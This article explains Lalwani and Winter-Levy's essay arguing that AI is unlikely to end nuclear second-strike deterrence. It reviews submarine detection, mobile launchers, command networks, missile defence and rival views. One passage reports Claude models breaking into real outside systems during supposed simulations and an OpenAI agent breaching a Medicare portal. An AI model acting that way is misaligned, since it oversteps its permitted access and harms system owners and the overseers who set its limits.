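# Nikita Lalwani on whether AI could upend nuclear deterrence

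## Lalwani's career, the 2025 essay and the claim it answers

Nikita Lalwani is a lawyer and former White House official who writes about technology and national security. In August 2025, she and Sam Winter-Levy, who researches the geopolitics of artificial intelligence (AI), published an essay in Foreign Affairs on whether AI could end nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attack or other grave acts by threatening nuclear retaliation. They concluded that AI probably won't take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, but could still make rivalry between nuclear powers more dangerous.

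Lalwani is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. According to its profile of her, *Nikita Lalwani*, she studied English at Yale and American history at Cambridge, reported from New Delhi for the Wall Street Journal and worked as a staff editor at Foreign Affairs. She also earned a law degree at Yale and clerked for two federal judges in New York, J. Paul Oetken of the district court and Raymond J. Lohier Jr. of the court of appeals. As senior adviser to the director of the CHIPS Program Office at the Commerce Department, she helped set up the office, which administers $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. She then became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nikita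 Lalwani* dates the Commerce job to 2022–2023 and the White House job to 2024–2025.

At the White House she covered semiconductors, AI, export controls and other parts of the technological competition with China. Nuclear weapons policy does not appear in that portfolio. Her other public work has a similar focus. In *Behind the Global Race for AI Dominance*, a Chicago Council podcast episode, she discussed chips, industrial policy and Beijing's ambitions. She therefore approaches deterrence from the technology side, and she and Winter-Levy rely on published work by specialists when they discuss submarines, missile trucks and interceptors.

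After leaving government, Lalwani joined the law firm Jenner & Block as an associate. The firm's July 2025 notice, *Steven Arango And Nikita Lalwani To Speak At Summer Institute*, lists her as a member of its AI task force. Her Carnegie profile, on a page with a 2026 copyright line, still shows her positions at both Jenner & Block and Carnegie as current.

Winter-Levy is a senior fellow in the same Carnegie programme and, like Lalwani, a former Foreign Affairs editor. He has a doctorate in politics from Princeton, with research on proxy warfare, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Sam Winter-Levy*. Just Security's *Sam Winter-Levy* lists him as an adjunct lecturer at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

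Their essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", appeared on 7 August 2025. Winter-Levy (2025) announced it on Bluesky that day, saying it was about the notion that whichever country wins the AI race will dominate the world unopposed. He wrote that winning could bring that much power only by undercutting nuclear deterrence, which he called "no small feat". Two weeks later the Bulgarian news site Fakti carried the essay as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025).

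Lalwani and Winter-Levy discussed the same topics at greater length with Luisa Rodriguez, a host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast deals largely with the risks of advanced AI. The conversation was recorded on 24 November 2025 and released on 10 March 2026 as *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* (80,000 Hours, 2026). Lalwani supplied most of the definitions and policy advice, while Winter-Levy took most of the questions about what AI might be able to do.

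### How a second strike works

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a country deters a rival by convincing it that its objective would be too difficult or too uncertain to achieve, or that the penalty for acting would outweigh the gain. Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening a penalty, and the threat is credible only if the victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate. This is why second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike, is important.

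If a country keeps all its missiles at a few known sites, a rival that hits those sites first faces no reply. In a crisis, the country therefore has reason to fire early, before it loses the missiles. If enough of the missiles would survive any attack, the rival gains nothing by going first, and the owner can wait. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In Lalwani's words, "a first strike would be suicidal". In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) dates the restraining effect of this condition on the great powers to the late 1950s, and thinks a large AI lead could end it.

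The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than its survivability, the likelihood that enough of it would outlast an attack to retaliate. The United States pursues survivability with three types of force: intercontinental ballistic missiles in hardened silos, ballistic missiles on nuclear-powered submarines that can stay submerged for months, and bombers. Silos rely on concrete for protection, submarines on concealment and bombers on movement. An attacker who gets around one of these protections still has to deal with the other two at the same time.

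Britain relies only on submarines for its nuclear deterrent. Russia and China put many of their land-based missiles on mobile launchers, trucks that carry and fire a missile and can move to avoid detection. The United States has no mobile launchers. Winter-Levy gave a political explanation, saying Americans would be "so freaked out" to see nuclear weapons on their roads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States instead keeps a much higher share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does.

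Because of these choices, an advance in AI would threaten some countries more than others. Software that could pick out missile trucks in satellite images would most threaten Russia and China, while sensors that could follow submarines across an ocean would most threaten Britain and the United States. A country that leads in AI could still have reason to worry about how AI affects its own deterrent.

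In the 80,000 Hours interview Lalwani gave three ways to defeat a second strike. They attack it at different stages:

- Destroy the weapons. A splendid first strike eliminates all of a rival's nuclear weapons before any can fire. The attacker has to know where every submarine and every mobile launcher is, all at once.
- Cut nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders. The weapons survive, but the order to use them never reaches the crews.
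- Intercept the missiles. The rival retaliates, and missile defences stop so much of the salvo that the threat of retaliation loses its force.

An attacker could also combine them, for instance by destroying most of a force on the ground so that the interceptors have far fewer missiles to stop.

Lalwani then separated two questions that discussions of AI and power often treat as one: whether AI will give states any of these capabilities, and whether a state that had them could turn them into geopolitical dominance. Someone who expects AI to provide the capabilities can still doubt that they would lead to dominance.

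### The claim of complete dominance

The essay argues mainly against a passage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

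They divide the military advantage it might bring into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples of weapons that could make this possible are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance. One state might then hold "complete dominance and control", and its rivals' survival would depend on its decisions.

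The monopoly might come from a "transparent ocean" that reveals where nuclear submarines are, AI systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile shield that removes a rival's ability to strike back. The first two correspond to destruction, one of Lalwani's three routes, and the shield corresponds to interception. The paper's closest match to the third route, command and control, is AI-made deceptions that confuse a rival about what is happening. The paper also allows for "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can foresee today.

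The last item is important because Hendrycks and colleagues do not rest their case on any single device. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so a country that alone possessed it might have the kind of advantage over its rivals that the Conquistadors had over the Aztecs. This argument is hard to rebut by assessing one weapon at a time. If someone shows that a given sensor will not find submarines, a proponent can reply that a superintelligence would come up with something better. Winter-Levy conceded in the interview that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate, and he distinguished that possibility from the methods he could assess.

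The paper's language is conditional throughout ("could", "might", "may"), and it refers to complete dominance only when discussing the strategic monopoly. It does not urge any country to seek such power, and it treats the pursuit itself as dangerous because a state that expects a rival to succeed may act while it still can. The authors recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres.

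If no AI lead can defeat a second strike, the monopoly is unachievable and one of the main reasons for attacking a rival's data centres becomes weaker. The case for attacking them does not disappear, since Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a state rushing to develop AI could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

### The thesis and the stakes

The essay's central claim is that as long as nuclear deterrence remains in place, the advantages that AI produces will not let states "fully impose their political preferences on one another", in the words that Winter-Levy reposted on Bluesky. The authors also accept that AI could have this effect if it did undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it really could then make a state unrivalled in its capacity to threaten, coerce and dominate. On this point they are closer to Hendrycks and his co-authors than the essay's framing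 might suggest. They mainly disagree with Hendrycks's group about how likely AI is to destroy a state's ability to launch a second strike, which they expect physical limits, countermeasures and the impossibility of a rehearsal to protect.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already addressed the question in March in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare that the Institute for Law & AI also carries. They wrote that if artificial general intelligence does not threaten deterrence, the winner of the race to build it will not "rule the world". If it does, they see a grave danger to international security whoever wins, because countries will take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to retaliate. They emphasize what frightened states might do, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani begin with what the winner could get away with.

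In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy drew on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis to explain why a second-strike capability limits coercion even by a state that is richer and better armed in every other respect. Contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of escalation to get it. A strong state can still compete with a weaker one, press it on many matters and even go to war with it, but threatening the weaker state's territory or the survival of its regime invites a nuclear response.

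As evidence the authors point to two countries that Washington cannot bend to its will. Winter-Levy and Lalwani put the US economy at almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and they attribute American difficulties with both largely to nuclear arsenals. (In the interview Winter-Levy gave the 1,000-fold figure for the United States and South Korea combined. South Korea's economy is small enough beside the American one that this hardly changes the ratio.)

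Russia fits the theory better than North Korea, whose force is small and exposed. According to *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Russia and China have secure second-strike forces and North Korea does not. Yet Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, judges that even this small arsenal has been able to deter the United States. If that is right, deterrence may require less than a secure second strike. That would support the authors' conclusion, because an AI-equipped attacker would have to do more than make retaliation doubtful. But North Korea defied Washington for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, so its arsenal cannot be the whole explanation.

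The comparison is also limited because a bigger economy does not by itself let a country locate submarines, whereas the advantage Hendrycks and his co-authors describe might. The Russian and North Korean examples support the claim that wealth does little to make a nuclear-armed state obey while its deterrent works, but they give no reason to think the deterrent would keep working against a superintelligence.

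Winter-Levy argues that whether deterrence persists or erodes will shape "both the risks and the stakes of the AI competition". If it persists, a country that comes second in AI may lose markets, influence and conventional military strength but still be able to refuse demands that threaten its existence. If it erodes, that country could lose its independence, and its government would have a reason to risk sabotage or war while it still could.

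## Why Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect retaliation to survive AI

Much of the technical evidence behind the essay comes from one academic project. Charles Glaser, a political scientist at MIT, organised a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Studies on whether new technology will let major powers disarm each other. Winter-Levy and Lalwani draw on four of its contributors: Tom Stefanick on submarines, Thomas MacDonald on mobile launchers, James Acton on nuclear command and control, and Laura Grego on missile defence (MIT Security Studies Program, *The End of MAD?*, 2025). Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, concludes from the articles that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm of retaliation, even if some survive. Because the four worked on a shared project, their agreement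 is somewhat weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

### Submarines

AI could help find submarines mainly by combining weak evidence. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a system that would merge sonar recordings with data from magnetic anomaly detectors, which register the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar, which might pick up a faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could extend the coverage, and hackers might break into the systems a navy uses to track its own submarines.

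Seawater stops radar almost completely, so a searcher depends largely on sound. Only low frequencies travel far, and the ocean distorts them. Navies design missile submarines to be quiet, and growing commercial traffic adds background noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, judges that the range at which submarines can hear one another is shrinking despite better sonar. In 2009 the British submarine Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. A searcher can also send out pulses of sound and listen for the echo, but the target can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo.

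The other sensors don't make up for this limitation. They can detect a submarine's magnetic disturbances only at close range. Radar can sometimes detect surface effects from a submerged boat, but Stefanick found no evidence that it can reliably track one moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean.

False alarms also limit what better software can do. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would still produce ten false contacts an hour. Making the algorithm less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more quiet submarines. Stefanick writes that neural networks improve classification when they have good training data, but that published systems still perform worse as the signal grows faint against the background.

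He also estimates how long a hunt might take. On his assumptions, ten attack submarines searching for five missile submarines have a 77% chance of finding all five within 180 days and about a 10% chance within 60 days. That implies a roughly 95% chance of finding any particular missile submarine in 180 days, and a little over 60% in 60 days. Ten is about two-fifths of the American attack submarines in the Pacific, based on the 2022 fleet numbers Stefanick gives, and the navy would want them for other work in a war over Taiwan. He concludes that a navy trying to find every missile submarine would have to trail each one continuously, beginning in peacetime.

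The defender can make all of this harder by jamming sensors or playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China, whose boats are easier to hear than American ones, keep them in "bastions", home waters protected by mines, aircraft, attack submarines and fixed sensors. AI may help the defender more here, because a navy can continuously record noise in its own waters and train its algorithms on the data. American boats rely instead on distance, with tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in.

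Some writers still expect the ocean to become transparent. David Stupples, in an article for City St George's, University of London, predicts that submarines will no longer move unseen. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could coordinate swarms of drones to find missile submarines and stalk them on patrol. Stefanick replies that drones would have to travel in and out of defended waters, where the defender could detect or deceive them, and that an ocean-scale surveillance network would be visible long before it was complete. A more recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), supports him. Sanchez reviewed the technologies discussed in this debate and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection, and that its gains are incremental.

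Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors roughly in parallel. People who expect one country to gain a decisive AI lead dispute that assumption, but even with such a lead, an attacker would have to find every submarine. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Glaser estimates that tens or low hundreds of warheads are enough to do potentially society-destroying damage, so a single submarine that escapes could be enough to retaliate on that scale.

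### Mobile launchers

AI looks more useful on land. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, Winter-Levy said, and machine learning is good at sorting through them. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides training data.

An attacker may need to know only roughly where a launcher is. In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where the launcher could be. It has a limited number of warheads, so software that shrinks the area lets it attack more launchers.

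This is also why driving faster is a countermeasure. Suppose a launcher can travel in any direction for the 30 minutes between its last sighting and the arrival of a warhead. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the speed. Roads and terrain would make the real areas smaller, but the attacker would still need many more warheads for the faster launcher.

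Lalwani listed other defences that need little technology. Crews can cover roads with netting, hide in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Decoy vehicles add targets and make the attacker less sure of each detection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add radio silence, and suggest that the defender could use its own AI to plant false information in channels that American intelligence monitors. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, though this would be provocative.

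Lalwani took much of this from MacDonald. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argues that other scholars underestimate the launchers because they tacitly assume that crews will operate them badly. He modelled several sensors working together, including radar satellites that can see through cloud, and found that simple changes in how crews operate could make the missiles survivable. His doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, similarly concludes that space-based radar has weaknesses that a defender can exploit cheaply. A 2021 research proposal, which the Stanton Foundation published as an example for applicants, describes two such weaknesses. One radar mode detects only moving targets, so a launcher can defeat it by parking, and another has a narrow field of view.

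In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could continuously follow China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple precautions. But he did not consider the missiles' survival guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. He thought neither government could be completely confident of the outcome.

Recent combat provides some evidence in the attacker's favor. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* recounts how Israel systematically destroyed Iranian mobile launchers and storage sites in 2025. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the following waves only tens. That rapid decline gives nuclear planners reason to worry. But Iran still fired tens of missiles after Israel had begun hunting its launchers, and a similar result against a nuclear force would be catastrophic for the attacker.

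Most of these defences also work only if the launchers have left their bases. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that in peacetime most of a country's weapons sit at known, fixed locations.

### Command and control

If an attacker can't find all the weapons, it might try to block the order to fire them. The American nuclear command and control network has more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, target airborne ones more precisely and improve anti-satellite weapons.

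Some parts of the network would survive even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 metres down in solid rock, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The curvature of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect a flying command post. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention that each major nuclear power has hundreds or thousands of satellites. Only a small share of those satellites watch for missile launches, so the total is less reassuring than it sounds.

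The essay cites Acton's argument that an attacker has to destroy as much of each component as it can while giving as little warning as possible. These aims conflict, because the loss of several radars and satellites at once is itself a warning. The victim may take it for the start of a nuclear attack and fire while it still can.

Winter-Levy considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control because it could ease that conflict. Rock and distance do not protect against malicious software. An intruder might disable early warning or interrupt the transmission of orders, and may find more openings as states replace analogue equipment with digital. Even a delay would help an attacker that was also hunting launchers and submarines.

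He also found it the hardest route to assess. Outsiders can estimate how sound travels through water, but they don't know what flaws a secret network contains, and its owner may not know either. Nuclear networks are probably among the best protected in any country. They have backups that run different software on different frequencies, and some use little digital technology. An attacker would probably need to stay inside for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion and escalate. AI will also help defenders find and patch flaws, and Winter-Levy left open which side it will help more.

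Evidence on AI hacking has grown since that conversation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

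Models have also become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a model working with one researcher took 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had reviewed for two years. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. In November another Claude model found a quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current US standards. Other discoveries, still unpublished, concern cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these discoveries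 led US officials to urge a faster move to new systems, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

None of these results involved access to a nuclear network. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and a health data portal is much easier to break into than a missile command. But after the HAWK result, years of expert study without finding a flaw are weaker evidence that a system is sound. A government that had got into a rival's nuclear network would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public evidence can't settle the question.

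A successful attack on the network might still not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire, and an attacker can't know whether it does. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected the destruction of the national command.

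### Missile defence

The last option is to shoot the missiles down after launch. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. Lalwani thought American defences would probably work against a single missile but would have a dramatically lower success rate against a barrage. Winter-Levy warned against taking comfort from Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets.

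AI could speed up several of these steps by predicting trajectories more accurately and shortening the time between detection and decision. Machine learning might distinguish warheads from decoys, which imitate their radar and heat signatures, and advances in materials might make interceptors lighter and more agile.

However, an algorithm needs reliable data on both decoys and warheads to tell them apart, and the data come from the rival. A country that knows its missile tests are being observed can hide its decoys or stage misleading tests to corrupt the training data. The cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each dollar of the other's weapons, also favours the attacker, because decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it, the defender needs ten interceptors per warhead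 even if none of them misses. Winter-Levy put the cost of an American system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's, at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

He referred to Grego's paper for how this competition is likely to develop. (Grego also co-chaired the study group behind *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), an American Physical Society report on the challenges of defending the United States.) He said that a new defence takes years to build and that rivals will use that time to respond. They can plan attacks from unexpected directions, add manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, fire everything at once or strike the defence system first.

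Even a perfect missile defense would leave other means of delivery. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles. A state could also release underwater drones near a port or smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance. Winter-Levy compared such smuggling to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had hidden deep inside Russia.

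### The odds of destroying everything

A simple calculation shows why Lalwani and Winter-Levy put so much weight on certainty. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per weapon, it is about 90%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

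Missile defence could improve these odds. If the attacker destroys each weapon with 99% probability and its interceptors stop nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only if the survivors arrive a few at a time, and a surviving submarine could fire a barrage of missiles, each carrying several warheads and decoys.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Launcher crews follow the same procedures and use the same kinds of decoy, and the attacker would probably look for all of them with the same software, so one flaw could cause many misses. In the extreme case, the attacker finds either everything or nothing. With the same 99% figure for each weapon, it has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of facing all 100 weapons. The average number of survivors is one in both versions. Shared causes of failure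 can therefore make a perfect strike more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they make a failed strike far worse.

They also limit what better sensors can achieve. If there is a 5% chance that the defender has a trick that defeats the whole system, the attacker's chance of success can't exceed 95%, however accurate its tracking is otherwise. The attacker also has no good way to learn whether the chance of such a trick is 5% or 30%, because the defender saves its best tricks for a war.

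An attacker can test some parts of its plan in advance. For example, it can follow a submarine for a month, or check its software for finding launchers against satellite images from an exercise. Malware is harder to test, Winter-Levy said, because trying it on the real network could look like the start of a first strike. The attacker has to build a replica instead, and the replica's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a system that its rival keeps secret.

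States may misjudge even their own equipment. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a US Strategic Command document on estimating the reliability of American weapons and command procedures. He argues that the methods may give commanders false confidence that their strikes will go as planned. An attacker would know much less about its rival's forces than the command knows about its own.

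Lalwani asked listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. The adviser could point to successful trials of individual sensors and weapons. But no one could have rehearsed hitting every submarine, launcher, silo and command post at almost the same moment, and a convincing rehearsal might provoke the retaliation the attack was supposed to prevent.

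## The case that an AI lead could break deterrence, and where the sides differ

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that no country could disarm a major nuclear rival today, but he thinks the main obstacle has always been cost rather than physical impossibility. In a June 2026 article, he writes that AI could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s. He doesn't mention the Foreign Affairs essay, so his article isn't a reply to it.

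### What cheaper engineering would change

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping a missile with the cost of building one. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. Each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence, so the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender can counter each dollar of missiles for ten cents.

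That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million and make the two sides' costs equal. Equal costs could still favour a much richer country, especially one that had already destroyed most of the missiles on the ground.

The company accounts he cites suggest that even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The other 31–51% pays for assembly, engineering and purchased parts. If AI made the first two categories free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, it would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the rest. Pimpale expects AI to remove some of it, because the price of a part also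 includes engineering labour. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

Misses and decoys raise the cost of defense. Pimpale estimates that current American interceptors are 55% accurate. At that rate, if each shot is independent, a defender needs six shots for a 99% chance of stopping one warhead. Six shots at $100,000 each still cost less than the missile. But if the warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender has to fire at all ten objects, which costs $6 million. Pimpale would use lasers to identify the decoys, so his economic argument depends on that working as well as on cheap interceptors.

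In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of his argument, the shield needs to stop only the missiles a first strike misses, perhaps a few dozen. He does not expect it to stop an intact arsenal. The strike would be easiest as a surprise in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their known garrisons and most submarines are in port. Only the handful of submarines at sea would be hard to find.

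However, a country would struggle to combine a surprise strike with a missile shield. Pimpale expects the shield to take three to five years to build and concedes that it would be very hard to hide. A rival that saw it being built could send its launchers out of their garrisons and keep them out. He nevertheless estimates that a country could go from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability in two to five years, because better research would let it answer countermeasures faster than its rival could produce them. He also says the strike might never become reliable, because much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and many people would have to coordinate without a leak.

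His argument requires a lasting lead, but not superintelligence. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equivalent AI long before even a two-year build-up was complete.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how the gap might grow. Once AI can do AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion, the leading country could scale up its research enormously and pull away from rivals that had been only months behind. They cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A country with sole access to it might then undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja were answering other critics of "Superintelligence Strategy", among them Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and not Lalwani and Winter-Levy. (Hendrycks's Center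 for AI Safety funds AI Frontiers, the publication that carried both this article and Pimpale's.)

A third argument, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its author thinks nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, which is useful only if it can develop or deploy AI of its own. In the author's view, a large American lead would "probably not" undermine deterrence in the case of China, which has a domestic AI industry. The author thinks Russia, which has almost no AI industry, might become economically obsolete, and that the smaller nuclear powers are even more exposed.

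The LessWrong author is also less confident than Pimpale about missile defence. The post estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At that ratio, the constellation of about 100,000 that Pimpale has in mind could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of a type that finished its boost faster. That might be enough to stop the remains of an arsenal, but a surviving submarine can fire its missiles from one place in quick succession.

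### How much certainty an attacker needs

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case is strongest if an attacker has to destroy its opponent's entire nuclear arsenal. Classic deterrence theory supports that standard. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, the theory is associated with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, and holds that mutual vulnerability makes further military competition pointless. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if AI helped the United States destroy 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons, the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States.

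Supporters of damage limitation say that the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 is enormous. Winter-Levy noted that damage limitation has long been US government policy, although it has less support among academics. Its supporters also argue that a country able to reduce the damage can make more credible threats to escalate. In their view, AI could weaken a rival's deterrent well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

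Suppose a country has 300 single-warhead missiles. An attacker destroys 90% of them on the ground, and its interceptors stop 90% of the rest. Three warheads get through. That is far below Glaser's estimate of what could destroy a society, but they could still destroy three cities. Winter-Levy said that whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the stakes and the leaders involved, not on technology.

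Cold War history gives the damage-limitation school some support. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green asks why the superpowers, especially the United States, kept competing between 1969 and 1979 if large arsenals had made competition pointless. Their behaviour suggests that governments value a partial advantage, though it does not show that they would start a nuclear war to use one.

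A government that launched an imperfect first strike in peacetime would have to accept losing several cities for a gain it did not need. If it expected nuclear war to begin soon anyway, it might prefer to strike first and lose fewer. But by then its rival would probably have moved its launchers out of their garrisons and sent more submarines to sea, so the strike would be hardest to carry out when it was most tempting. This is a problem for Pimpale's scenario, which needs either a leader willing to lose cities in peacetime or a shield good enough to make such losses unlikely.

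Some decision-makers might accept much greater losses. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the post's author suggests that an authoritarian government could act with a smaller military lead than a democracy would want. One reader goes further and imagines an AI that would let 99% of its own side be destroyed, because the surviving 1% could restore the rest from backups. Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss states whose leaders fear losing their cities, so their argument is little reassurance about an AI that controls its own forces.

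### Whether rivals can adapt in time

Winter-Levy accepts that the countermeasures he relies on take time. In his account, the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states respond. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens, a period when one side has a new capability that the other cannot yet counter.

Something similar happened during the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Green and Austin Long argue that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit, because the United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) praises their research but warns that sceptics will object to how often they write "likely" and "could have". Winter-Levy cites the same work and says Soviet submarines were vulnerable from roughly the 1960s to the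 1980s. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. He adds that the American advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike.

The Soviet response was slow partly because Moscow didn't know how exposed it was. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American leaders kept their success in the 1960s secret until a spy ring revealed it and the Soviets adapted. The United States then needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Both sides of the AI debate can use this history, because a major power left a dangerous gap open for years but narrowed it after learning of it, despite its rival's better technology.

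AI could make such gaps harder to notice. Rivals of the United States would notice a new missile shield or a network of ocean sensors, but Winter-Levy conceded that a sudden improvement in software for analysing data the country already collects might be nearly invisible to them.

A secret advantage is of little use for coercion, though. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between revealing a military capability for political gain and hiding it so that it will work in war. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A very large AI lead could create that condition, so a country might show its rival what it could do and still keep the advantage. With a small lead, it would have to choose between secrecy and leverage.

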